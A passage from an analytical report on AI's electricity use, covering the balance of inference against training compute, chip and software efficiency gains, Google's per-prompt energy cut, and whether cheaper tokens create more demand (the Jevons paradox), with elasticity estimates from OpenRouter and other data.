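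Even Anthropic's split may be less lopsided than it looks, because Amazon and other cloud companies also run its models for their customers. By You's estimate, counting this work would have raised Anthropic's total compute by about 25% at the end of 2025. If the bill in the filing leaves this work out, including it raises inference from a third of the total to nearly half.

The answer also depends on whether compute is classified by type of work or by purpose. When a model writes 16 attempts at a maths problem during training, the chips are doing inference, but the purpose is training. If half of Anthropic's research compute went on models writing text, about two thirds of its total compute would be inference by type of work, but only one third by purpose. Grid planners care more about the type of work, because it determines how steady the load is.

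Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes, among other things, that companies publish how they allocate their compute. Anthropic's first snapshot covered one week in July, when AI-driven research took about 12% of R&D compute and safety work about 6% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Neither figure separates reinforcement learning from pretraining, or final runs from experiments.

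### The return of pretraining

Wiesner and colleagues wrote in 2025 that pretraining was running into diminishing returns. OpenAI's data fit that claim for the years up to 2025, but not for 2026.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each actual next token in text it has not seen, and lower is better. OpenAI used its own code as the test text.

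Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. This means perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model's prediction is spread across, went from falling 2% a year to falling 14%.

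The size of the jump is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI also changed how it cuts text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and progress before 2026 would look slower than it was. Mowshowitz still thinks the speed-up is real. By his reading, GPT-5.2 was barely better at prediction than GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, and the gains resumed with GPT-5.3.

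The effect on electricity use depends on the cause, which OpenAI's chart doesn't show. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. If OpenAI simply made its runs much bigger, pretraining will regain some of the share it lost to reinforcement learning, and peak power at the largest sites will rise. Larger models would also use more energy per token, including during reinforcement learning.

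Better methods could produce the same curve with little extra electricity. McCandlish's figure supports this, and so does *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* by Magic, a company that builds coding models. Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the calculations, for about $0.5 million. It then scaled up its own run tenfold and got a better model.

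Pretraining and reinforcement learning also substitute for each other. OpenAI has proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss. Responding for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that this measure does not capture reinforcement learning at all. According to Lorica's summary, Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning.

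For the same reason, diminishing returns in reinforcement learning would not necessarily leave chips idle. A company could move them to pretraining or experiments, and its electricity use would stay about the same. The growth of AI's electricity use therefore depends less on reasoning than Wiesner and colleagues suggest, but it is no more likely to stop.

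## How much further can efficiency gains go?

The best data-centre buildings have very little energy overhead left to cut. New AI chips still do 30–40% more calculations per watt each year, and better software has recently cut the energy used for a typical answer much faster. But AI's electricity use keeps rising because companies are adding computing power faster than efficiency improves. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If calculations per watt improve by 35% a year, the electricity needed to run each quarter's new chips grows by about 85% a year.

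### Buildings

The IEA puts the PUE of the best large sites at 1.1–1.2 and that of older or company-run sites at 1.5–1.7. Moving a server from a building with a PUE of 1.6 to one with a PUE of 1.2 gives a one-time saving of two thirds of the overhead (mostly cooling and power conversion) and a quarter of total electricity use.

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's data centres use an average of 1.09 units of electricity for every unit used by their computing equipment. Eliminating all of that overhead would save only 8% of the data centres' electricity. Wiesner and colleagues are right that the best sites are no longer improving much.

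Ordinary data centres have more room to improve. If every data centre in the world had the American average PUE of 1.45 and all of them reached 1.1, their total electricity use would fall by 24%. At the 17% growth rate of 2025, less than two years of growth would cancel that saving. Operators can't make the change quickly, because a building's cooling system and local climate largely fix its PUE when it is built. AI-focused data centres would gain least, since they already have a PUE of about 1.15.

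Much of the electricity that PUE counts as useful goes to equipment other than GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs draw about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. At a PUE of 1.15, overhead takes 13%, which leaves about 47% for the processors, memory, network equipment and fans around the GPUs. Some of that power use can still be cut. Oviedo and colleagues cite savings of 15–20% from cooling chips with liquid instead of air. Agents may increase it, however, because their model calls are part of longer workflows that, as Mytton notes in *AI data center energy in 2026*, also need ordinary processors, storage and databases.

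### Chips

The IEA reports that the performance per watt of leading AI chips has risen by 30–40% a year over the past decade, but that the gains are uneven and gradually slowing. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports a rate that doubles efficiency about every two years. Google reports that its data centres deliver more than six times as much computing per unit of electricity as they did five years earlier, or about 43% more each year.

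The energy efficiency of computing as a whole used to improve faster. Bashir and colleagues write that from the 1950s to 2010, the number of calculations per unit of energy at full load doubled every 1.57 years, a pattern known as Koomey's law. A later analysis found that from 2000 onwards the number doubled only every 2.6 years, which is a rise of 31% a year instead of 55%.

The main reason is that engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy in proportion to its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it) and the square of the voltage:

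energy per switch ∝ capacitance × voltage²

When engineers made transistors 30% smaller, the capacitance fell by about 30%, and for decades they could lower the voltage by 30% as well. Energy per switch then fell to 0.7 × 0.7² = 0.34 of its previous level. But transistors leak current at very low voltages even when they are off, so in the 2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage in proportion to transistor size. With the voltage fixed, the same shrinkage saves 30% of the energy per switch instead of 66%.

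Chip designers have made up part of the loss in other ways. AI chips devote more of their area to the one kind of arithmetic that models need, use shorter numbers, and have faster memory. Oviedo and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia's Blackwell chips do 47–82% more calculations per watt than the H100 at the same number length. The two generations came out about two years apart, so the gain is roughly 21–35% a year, which is at best in the middle of the long-run range.

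Calculations per watt is also an incomplete measure of a chip's efficiency because it leaves out the energy used to move data, which the IEA says is a growing share of what AI systems use. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a new index that rates chips for inference by their memory and the links between chips as well as their arithmetic. Based on that index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If arithmetic per watt rose by 35%, agent capacity per watt rose about 2.4-fold.

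Some of the efficiency gains came from improving memory, which had been the tightest constraint and had left arithmetic capacity unused. That benefit shrinks once the two are in balance. Two other changes may extend the gains. Stacking memory on top of the processor shortens the distance that data travels, although it makes the chip hotter and harder to manufacture. Optical links use less energy than electrical ones, and manufacturers have begun producing them for connections between racks. The IEA expects optical links between individual chips from about 2027–2028 but says their effect on whole data centres is uncertain.

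### The physical limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing, known as the Landauer limit. Erasing one bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. An H100 chip does up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit calculations per joule, so each takes at least 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, some 250 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

The real gap is smaller, because each calculation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand bits, the H100 is still about 250,000 times above the limit, and chips improving by 35% a year would take about 40 years to reach it. Bashir and colleagues cite an estimate that computing would reach the limit by 2050, but that estimate assumed efficiency would double every 1.5 years, faster than recent progress.

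Conventional chips will almost certainly stop improving well before that point. Their transistors need far more than the minimum energy to switch reliably, and must also charge the wires that connect them. Bashir and colleagues say nobody knows how close chips can get to the limit in practice. In theory, reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could go below the limit, but no practical machine exists.

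Wiesner and colleagues expect efficiency to improve more slowly, partly because of the fundamental energy limit, the limit on how much heat chips can shed, and the end of regular transistor shrinking. The fundamental limit is too distant to explain a slowdown this decade, but the other two are already affecting chip design.

### Software and models

There is no comparable limit so far on how fast software efficiency can improve. Research from 2024 cited by the IEA found that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen 2.8-fold a year. That estimate predates most reasoning models. In 2026, the company Magic matched DeepSeek's base model with a fiftieth of the calculations. Epoch AI found that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the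 level. Cost is a loose guide to energy use because it also depends on chip prices.

The savings come from a handful of techniques.

**Quantisation** stores a model's parameters as shorter numbers, so chips have less data to fetch for every token. A model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 gigabytes at 16 bits, 27 at 8 bits and 13.5 at 4 bits. Oviedo and colleagues report that going from 16 to 8 bits let H100 servers generate 1.4–2.4 times as many tokens per second. They expect another 1.5–3 times from even shorter numbers, if the answers stay as good. Only a few more halvings are possible before a single bit is left. New number formats have also taken three to four years to spread in past cycles, according to Epoch AI.

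**Speculative decoding** exploits the fact that a model can check several tokens in parallel but can only write them one at a time. A small model drafts the next few tokens cheaply. The large model checks them all in one pass, keeps them up to the first mistake, and adds one token of its own. If the draft has *k* tokens and each is right with probability *p*, the large model gets on average

tokens per pass = (1 − p^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − p)

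With four drafted tokens and *p* = 0.8, each pass produces an average of 3.4 tokens instead of one. Drafting also takes time, and published tests show speeds 2–3 times higher. The technique saves less on a full server, where the chips have little spare computing capacity to check drafts that turn out wrong.

**Smaller models** need less computation per token. Developers can train one to imitate a larger model's answers, which is called distillation. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that this cuts energy use by a factor of 5–10. Models with 7–70 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, performed about as well as models three to five times their size. A mixture-of-experts model gets part of this benefit without being smaller, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token.

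Batching, which fetches the parameters once for many users, works better with small models because they leave more memory for each user's conversation. Many operators now also process the prompt and generate the answer on separate machines, each set up for its task, which has raised output by 1.4–2.3 times.

**Shorter reasoning** reduces the number of tokens a model writes, while the other techniques reduce the energy used per token. Some models adjust how long they reason, and write up to 40% fewer tokens with little loss of accuracy. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that letting a model skip written reasoning on easy questions can cut the energy of those answers by a factor of five or more. Routing software can do something similar by choosing a model for each question. In one test, it kept 97% of the answer quality at a quarter to half the cost.

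### Google's 33-fold cut

Google has published the largest measured gain. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median text prompt in the Gemini app fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, to 0.24 Wh. Better models cut energy use 23-fold, and fuller use of the machines cut it 1.4-fold. Together these make a 32-fold cut, so new chips account for almost none of the improvement, although the paper also lists Google's own chips among the likely causes.

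Google mostly used the methods described above. It adopted mixture-of-experts designs, trained its models to work with lower-precision numbers, and distilled its large models into smaller ones called Flash and Flash-Lite. It also moved models between machines as demand changed, so that fewer machines sat idle.

The result reflects Google's starting point more than the pace that others can expect. A 33-fold cut to 0.24 Wh implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, well above even the pessimistic 3 Wh that De Vries-Gao had estimated for ChatGPT in 2023. Some of the cut therefore came from removing unusual waste. Using machines more fully can save little more, since idle machines accounted for only a tenth of the energy per prompt in 2025.

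Google's median is the average energy per prompt for whichever model serves the middle prompt, so it can also exaggerate the change. Suppose 60% of prompts go to a large model that uses 5 Wh per prompt and 40% to a small one that uses 0.2 Wh. The median is 5 Wh. If a fifth of all prompts then move from the large model to the small one, the median drops to 0.2 Wh, a 25-fold cut, but the average falls only from 3.1 to 2.1 Wh. Google doesn't publish its mix of models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 33-fold cut came from a shift like this. Google chose the median because a few very energy-intensive prompts can distort an average, but those prompts still add to total electricity use.

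Even with these reservations, the cut is strong evidence against Wiesner and colleagues' view that software improvements are now tightly limited. A service that sends most of its questions to well-run small models can use far less energy per answer than it did a year earlier.

### Microsoft's further 8 to 20 times

Oviedo and colleagues estimated how much efficiency a large AI service could gain from techniques that companies already use in places or are close to adopting, and that the researchers expect to spread within the next generation of chips or models. They started from a busy H100 server in 2025, which uses a median of 0.31 Wh for an ordinary query.

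| Source of savings | Range assumed | Median ordinary query if only this improves |
|---|---|---|
| Models (distillation, shorter numbers, more efficient designs) | 1.5–10 times | 0.08 Wh |
| Serving (routing, speculative decoding, separate machines) | 1.5–5 times | 0.11 Wh |
| Chips and buildings | 1.5–2.5 times | 0.16 Wh |

Multiplying the three upper ends would give a 125-fold improvement, but the techniques overlap. For example, a small model that already runs in large batches gains less from better batching. The researchers therefore combined more modest values. Cautious values of 1.5 for hardware, 2 for serving and 2.5 for models give about an 8-fold improvement, and more optimistic values of 2, 2.5 and 4 give a 20-fold one. Long reasoning answers benefit about as much as short ones. Improving either the models or the serving alone would cut the energy use of a long answer from 3.91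 Wh to about 1–1.5 Wh.

Much of the hardware gain in this estimate has already happened, because Blackwell chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2025. The estimate also relies on published results for individual techniques, which researchers often measure under favourable conditions. It leaves out the energy needed to read long inputs, which is most of what coding agents use. An agent that re-reads its history at every step would save energy with smaller models and lower-precision numbers, but very little with faster text generation.

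### Reasoning without writing it down

Models could also save energy by writing out fewer reasoning steps. In November 2026, OpenAI researchers reported that models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning closely follows improvements in pretraining. A better pretrained model might therefore need no written reasoning for a problem that took an earlier one 5,000 tokens.

Whether this saves electricity depends on how much larger the better model is:

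energy per answer ≈ tokens written × energy per token

A larger model that uses three times as much energy per token as a smaller one, but writes a tenth as many tokens, uses 70% less energy per answer. If it writes a third as many, the two use the same amount. In tests by Wilhelm and colleagues, the larger model used far less energy, but the questions were multiple-choice, so a model could answer in one token.

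Epoch AI found in 2025 that models' responses to benchmark questions were getting longer. Even if a model can solve today's problems without written reasoning, its developer can still let it write at length to solve harder ones. The saving would then appear on everyday questions but not on the difficult ones that companies compete over.

### The same task, or the model people choose?

Much of the disagreement about efficiency depends on whether people mean the energy needed for a fixed task or the energy used by the models people choose. The energy needed for a fixed task, such as translating a letter to a given standard, is falling very quickly, but the energy used by the models people choose need not fall, because they keep choosing more capable ones.

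Using a larger model or turning on reasoning can easily outweigh a gain in efficiency. According to the IEA's figures for GPU electricity, an answer without reasoning takes 0.05 Wh from the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 and 0.31 Wh from a model with 235 billion parameters, so moving to the larger model cancels a sixfold efficiency gain. Turning on R1's reasoning instead cancels a gain of about 150-fold.

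Ostrovsky writes that the energy needed to train and run a model of a given ability is falling rapidly, but that growth in model size outweighs the saving. The IEA notes that companies tend to provide more capability than a task needs, because they face competition and users expect the best. A shortage of computing could counter this tendency. Epoch AI expects higher prices to move everyday users to smaller models, which will soon match today's best.

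### Chip supply against performance per watt

Software can change how many answers a chip produces, but a busy chip draws nearly the same power whatever it is running. For the electricity that AI chips use in total, what counts is how many there are and how much power each one draws. The growth of electricity use follows from two rates:

growth in electricity = growth in computing capacity ÷ growth in performance per watt

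Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If performance per watt improves 35% a year, the electricity these chips use would grow 85% a year (2.5 ÷ 1.35 = 1.85), doubling about every 13 or 14 months. Efficiency gains of 30% or 40% would change that growth only to 92% or 79%.

To hold electricity use flat, performance per watt would have to grow 2.5-fold a year, which no generation of chips has come close to achieving. A gain of 35% a year would have been more than enough in the 2010s, when the number of compute instances in data centres grew by 26% a year. Instances are only a rough measure of computing, but the comparison suggests that the stability ended more because computing grew faster than because chips improved more slowly.

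Other data on computing and power give similar results:

| What is growing | Computing, per year | Performance per watt, per year | Electricity or power, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 1.35 times (assumed) | 1.85 times |
| World stock of AI chips, 2025 | 3 times | 1.35 times (assumed) | 2.2 times |
| Largest single AI data centre | 3.3 times | 1.43 times (implied) | 2.3 times |
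| OpenAI's data centres, 2025 | 4 times | 1.33 times (implied) | 3 times |

According to two Epoch AI series, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months.

The growth in chip sales may be slowing. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 reached the market after ChatGPT's release. Growth has shown signs of slowing further since 2024, but Epoch AI says these aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. The sales figures don't yet include Nvidia's next chip, Rubin.

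### Why measured growth was lower in 2025

The IEA found that electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, well below 85%. The gap is wider if one starts from the world's stock of chips, which tripled that year.

Delays between buying a chip and switching it on are one likely cause. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for such a delay when it estimates OpenAI's computing from Nvidia's sales. A constant delay makes electricity use rise later but just as fast, while a lengthening delay temporarily slows the rise. If the delay grew by four months during 2025, only eight months' worth of growth would have reached the data centres, and an underlying growth rate of 85% would have appeared as 51% (1.85^(8/12) = 1.51). The shortage of grid connections makes a longer delay plausible, though nobody has published a measurement of it.

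Performance per watt may also have improved by more than 35% that year, since gains come in steps when one chip generation replaces another. It would have to rise by 67% for 2.5-fold growth in computing to increase electricity use by only 50%. That is within the 47–82% range for the change from the H100 to Blackwell, but the whole stock of chips can't have improved that fast, because chips stay in use for years. Epoch AI finds that older Nvidia generations drop below half of total computing power only about four years after their launch.

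A third possibility is that the two estimates count different things. Epoch AI put the world's AI data-centre capacity at about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025. AI-focused data centres used about 150 TWh that year, an average of 17 gigawatts. The two figures are consistent if capacity roughly doubled over the year and ran at about 80% of its maximum. But the IEA counts only the electricity used by sites with large numbers of accelerators, which leaves out the AI chips in ordinary data centres.

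These explanations imply different growth in 2026 and 2027. If chips were idle for lack of power, their electricity use has only been delayed, and growth should speed up as sites are connected. If Blackwell's efficiency explains the gap, growth should return to about 85% once the switch to the new chips is complete, unless Rubin brings an equally large efficiency gain.

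## Do efficiency gains save electricity or create more demand?

Efficiency gains make AI cheaper, which increases its use, and the extra use probably cancels much of the electricity saved. It is unclear whether it cancels all of it, because estimates of how strongly buyers respond to price disagree on this point and each has a known bias. Improvements that lower only the electricity bill, such as better cooling, keep most of their savings, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI and so these improvements barely lower its price.

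### Jevons's coal

Wiesner and colleagues recount that in 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed Britain's total coal consumption rising as steam engines improved, even though the better engines burned less coal for the same work. The greater efficiency made coal more attractive as a source of power and opened up new applications for it.

Suppose a new engine needs a third of the coal for each hour of work. If factories then run their engines for twice as many hours, coal use falls by a third. If they run them for five times as many hours, it rises by two thirds. Economists call the extra use a rebound effect, and call it the Jevons paradox when it is larger than the saving.

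In a paper on open AI models, Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026, *Position*) distinguish three kinds of rebound. Direct rebound occurs when, for example, a programmer asks a cheaper chatbot more questions. Indirect rebound comes from new uses, such as a company having a model read every customer email when it had never paid anyone to do so. Economy-wide rebound comes from the growth that higher productivity brings.

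### When extra use outweighs the saving

Whether energy use rises or falls depends on two numbers. One is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in use when the price falls by 1%. The other is the share of the service's cost that the efficiency gain affects. If a gain affects the whole cost, halving the energy intensity halves the price. If it affects only part of the cost, the price falls by less:

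price ∝ intensity^share

Use responds to the price according to the elasticity:

service ∝ price^(−elasticity) = intensity^(−elasticity × share)

Energy is service multiplied by intensity, so:

energy ∝ intensity^(1 − elasticity × share)

If elasticity × share is less than 1, a fall in intensity reduces energy use. At exactly 1, energy use doesn't change. Above 1, energy use rises, which is the Jevons paradox. The table shows what happens when intensity halves.

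| Price elasticity | Share of cost affected | Service | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100% | 1.62 times | 0.81 times |
| 1.0 | 100% | 2.00 times | 1.00 times |
| 1.2 | 100% | 2.30 times | 1.15 times |
| 1.2 | 10% | 1.09 times | 0.54 times |

At an elasticity of 0.7, users give back more than half of the saving, but energy use still falls by 19%. At 1.2 it rises by 15%. In the last row the buyers are just as responsive as in the row above, but the price has hardly moved, so there is little for them to respond to. (The formula treats the share as constant while intensity falls. For the last row, a calculation without that simplification gives 0.53.)

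The share is very different for different kinds of efficiency. An H100 chip with its part of the server and cooling draws about 1.07 kW. If electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that is 11 cents an hour, or about 5% of a rental price of $2. Cutting a building's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 reduces the electricity for each calculation by 25%, and at an elasticity of 1.2 total electricity use still falls by 24%. With a share of 5%, the elasticity would have to exceed 20 before more use wiped out the saving. (At a site whose grid connection is already full, the operator may use the freed power to run more chips.)

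Software that gets twice as many tokens from the same chip halves the cost of both chip time and electricity per token, which together make up nearly the whole cost of serving a model. New chips fall between this and improvements that save only electricity, since they usually do more work per dollar as well as per watt. The techniques that have cut energy per answer fastest are therefore also the most likely to increase use.

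### Why reasoning might have no saturation point

Wiesner and colleagues also say that a direct rebound requires both better efficiency and elastic demand. They argue that for most of computing's history demand wasn't elastic enough, because each service was limited by the size of its market or by human attention. For example, a person can watch at most 24 hours of video a day, even if streaming gets cheaper.

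The attention limit doesn't apply to a model's reasoning, because users don't have to read it. An answer takes the same time to read whether the model wrote 500 or 50,000 tokens before it. Some reasoning methods can use almost any amount of computing on one question. In "tree of thought" reasoning, the model tries several next steps, judges them, and drops the weak ones. If it tried three options at each step and dropped none, it would follow 243 lines of reasoning after five steps and 59,049 after ten.

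Training data is also less of a limit now that models learn from their own attempts. Wiesner and colleagues say that when human text was the limit, developers turned to smaller, more efficient models, and the efficiency gains cut energy use. Now that more computing keeps producing better models, they expect companies to use any savings for more computing.

Market prices fit the idea that buyers use efficiency gains to get better answers instead of paying less. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025, as they kept choosing better models. On a benchmark index that runs from 0 to 1, the model behind the median token scored 0.30 in January and 0.44 at the end of the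 year.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that from 2020 to 2026, token prices halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of model and every 1.55 years for the middle class. Flagship prices showed almost no trend, because reasoning models cost on average 31.5 times as much as others.

### What can still limit demand

In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Bashir and colleagues wrote that computing's possible applications "still seem limitless". In 2007, the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that data centres' energy use would double if past trends continued. Their energy use instead grew by 24% from 2005 to 2010 and by 4% from 2010 to 2014. So people have been wrong before in expecting a fast-growing service to overwhelm the power supply.

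This precedent is weaker than it looks, because the forecast was wrong mainly about efficiency. Demand kept growing while electricity use was stable. The number of compute instances rose 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, while energy per instance fell by 84%. If cheaper computing had caused all of that growth, elasticity × share would have been 1.03, just above the point where added demand cancels the efficiency savings. The true figure must be lower, since smartphones, faster networks and new services would have raised demand anyway. The period therefore offers little support for the claim by Wiesner and colleagues that saturation helped to hold electricity use down, or for critics who expect demand for reasoning to saturate because demand for earlier services did.

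Diminishing returns are a more serious objection. On the AIME exam, o1 went from 74% correct with one attempt per problem to 83% with the consensus of 64 attempts. If each attempt used 3.9 Wh, the median for a long answer in Microsoft's simulation, the 63 extra attempts would use 246 Wh per problem. Each additional correct answer would then take about 2,700 Wh, roughly 500 times as much as a correct answer from a single attempt.

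That sounds as though it must stop people from buying more reasoning, but it doesn't follow. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing adds the same value *v* to an answer. The buyer keeps adding computing until the next unit is worth no more than its price:

*v* ÷ (2.3 × computing) = price, so price × computing = 0.43 *v*

A buyer who values every tenfold increase in reasoning equally spends the same amount on each answer at any price. If each increase is worth $1 to them, they spend 43 cents, and when the price halves they buy twice as much reasoning, an elasticity of exactly 1. Demand can therefore grow without ever saturating, even if the cost of better answers rises exponentially. But if the price of reasoning is proportional to the energy it uses, the energy per answer stays the same, and total energy use rises only if people ask more questions.

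A fixed budget has the same effect. A company that spends $1 million a year on tokens whatever their price will buy twice as many when the price halves, so the elasticity is again 1. Efficiency gains raise electricity use only if buyers spend more on AI in total when it gets cheaper, and they may not do so even if they have endless uses for computing.

Many tasks do seem to reach a point where a better model adds little. Demirer and colleagues found that the models used for translation averaged 0.32 on the index, those used for trivia questions 0.37, and those used for programming 0.51. At the end of 2025 the best available model scored above 0.7, but 90% of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or lower. Customers apparently decided that the best model wasn't worth its price for most work. Across models, a score 0.1 higher goes with a price almost 50% higher.

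How quickly customers leave an old model is another sign of whether demand is saturated. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked every model version sold through OpenRouter. In programming, a leading model's share of tokens halves about every nine weeks as better rivals appear. In role-play, halving takes seven months, and in translation the share doesn't fall at all, apparently because users found a model that was good enough and stayed with it. But programming, which shows the least sign of saturation, makes up half of the tokens that OpenRouter sorts by use.

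### How buyers respond to token prices

The price elasticity of demand for tokens is hard to measure. Better models cost more and attract more users, which makes demand look less sensitive to price than it is. The whole market is also growing for other reasons, which makes demand look more sensitive.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, compares models with one another and finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. Expensive models are popular because they are good, so this comparison is weak evidence of how use would change if the same model became cheaper.

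Demirer and colleagues controlled for differences in quality by studying open models, which several companies can run and sell. The copies are identical, so buyers can compare them largely on price, speed and reliability. In 32,539 daily records, comparing all sales on the same day gave an elasticity of 0.55, while comparing only sellers of the same model gave 1.08. Also accounting for each model's daily fluctuations and each seller's own appeal gave 1.11, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.5.

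This is the most careful estimate, but it measures how buyers choose between sellers, so it overstates how much total demand responds to price. Suppose two companies each sell 100 units of a model. One cuts its price by 10% and sells 111 units, eight of which come from its rival. That seller's elasticity is 1.1. Total sales rise only 1.5%, from 200 to 203 units, while the average price falls 5%, so the market's elasticity is 0.3. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheap sellers automatically, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are.

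The researchers conclude that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. They leave the long run open because companies take time to decide whether and how to use AI. A company's immediate response to a price cut doesn't show what it will build over the next two years if it expects prices to keep falling.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI discounted two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, but left a third, Sol, at its list price, which created a rough experiment. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports the results. For most of the 19 days studied, Terra cost 60% less than at launch and Luna 90% less. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 1.1-fold for Sol. These figures imply price elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

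Most of that growth came from users switching models. Terra and Luna's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, while other companies' models lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9. Daily use was 1.38 times as high after the programme as during it, which OpenRouter presents as a sign that large customers stayed. That comparison needs care because OpenAI had also cut its list prices on 30 July, so Luna was still 80% cheaper than at launch, and the period covers only six days.

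Price and use over longer periods show larger responses. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares the weeks of 5 January and 16 November. The average price fell by 83% and spending rose 7.6-fold. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, uses data from Ramp, a company that handles businesses' spending. Customers' token use rose 11.1-fold and their spending 4.7-fold, so each token cost them 58% less. (Tunguz puts the price fall at 43%, presumably on a different measure.)

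| Evidence | What it compares | Implied elasticity | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI* | Different models | about 0.06 | Too low: dearer models are better |
| Demirer and colleagues | Sellers of the same model | 1.1 | Too high: buyers switch sellers |
| OpenRouter, Luna | One model before and during a discount | about 1.1 | Too high: buyers switch models |
| OpenRouter, Terra | One model before and during a discount | about 1.9 | Too high: buyers switch models |
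| EconoTimes | One marketplace, January to November 2026 | about 2.1 | Too high: demand was growing anyway |
| Tunguz | Businesses' token spending over time | about 2.8 | Too high: demand was growing anyway |

The last two rows would show a Jevons paradox if cheaper tokens had caused all the growth, but lower prices can't explain all of it. By Zhang and colleagues' count, the number of tokens passing through OpenRouter rose from 12 billion a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. This almost 14,000-fold growth came mainly from new customers and new uses. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch models, and the data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and the AI companies' own consumer apps.

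More recent figures are lower. EconoTimes reports that OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.2 in the fourth. In the latest four-week comparison, token use rose by 39% and spending didn't grow. On these numbers, elasticity is approaching one, since flat spending with falling prices means that use is rising just as fast as prices fall. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes it as falling ever closer to zero, but an elasticity of zero would mean that cheaper tokens brought no extra use.

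*Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) finds a similar result for Google, whose token volume grew 330-fold in two years while prices fell almost as fast. Not every seller has reached this point, though. Tunguz contrasts the Ramp data with the 13.6-fold growth in sales reported in Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing.

### Cheaper tokens and cheaper chips

Token prices are an unreliable guide to electricity use, because a company can cut its prices without using less energy. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI credited more efficient serving when it cut Luna's price by about 80%, to 20 cents per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Pressure from cheap Chinese models was also growing. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* describes one set of changes that lowered the cost of serving by 20%.

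The effect of a price cut on electricity use depends heavily on how much the energy per token falls with it. At an elasticity of 1.1, an 80% price cut increases token use 5.9-fold. If the energy per token also fell by 80%, Luna's electricity use would rise by 17%. If it fell by only 20%, electricity use would rise 4.7-fold. Some of this increase would replace electricity used by rival models, and any part that came from thinner profit margins would not be a rebound from efficiency.

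Chip rents are a better guide than token prices to whether efficiency is reducing the need for computing. If each chip produces more tokens and demand for tokens doesn't keep up, companies need fewer chips and rents should fall. In October 2026, Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, questioned the strength of demand for computing because token prices had tumbled. A month later, Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, showed that GPU rents had risen during the year while token prices fell.

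Rising chip rents mean that buyers wanted more computing than before, even though each token needed less of it. We would expect this if growth in use had offset the efficiency gains. It doesn't prove that the gains caused the extra use, because companies also rent chips for training and experiments, and more people were using AI regardless of price.

### New uses of cheaper AI

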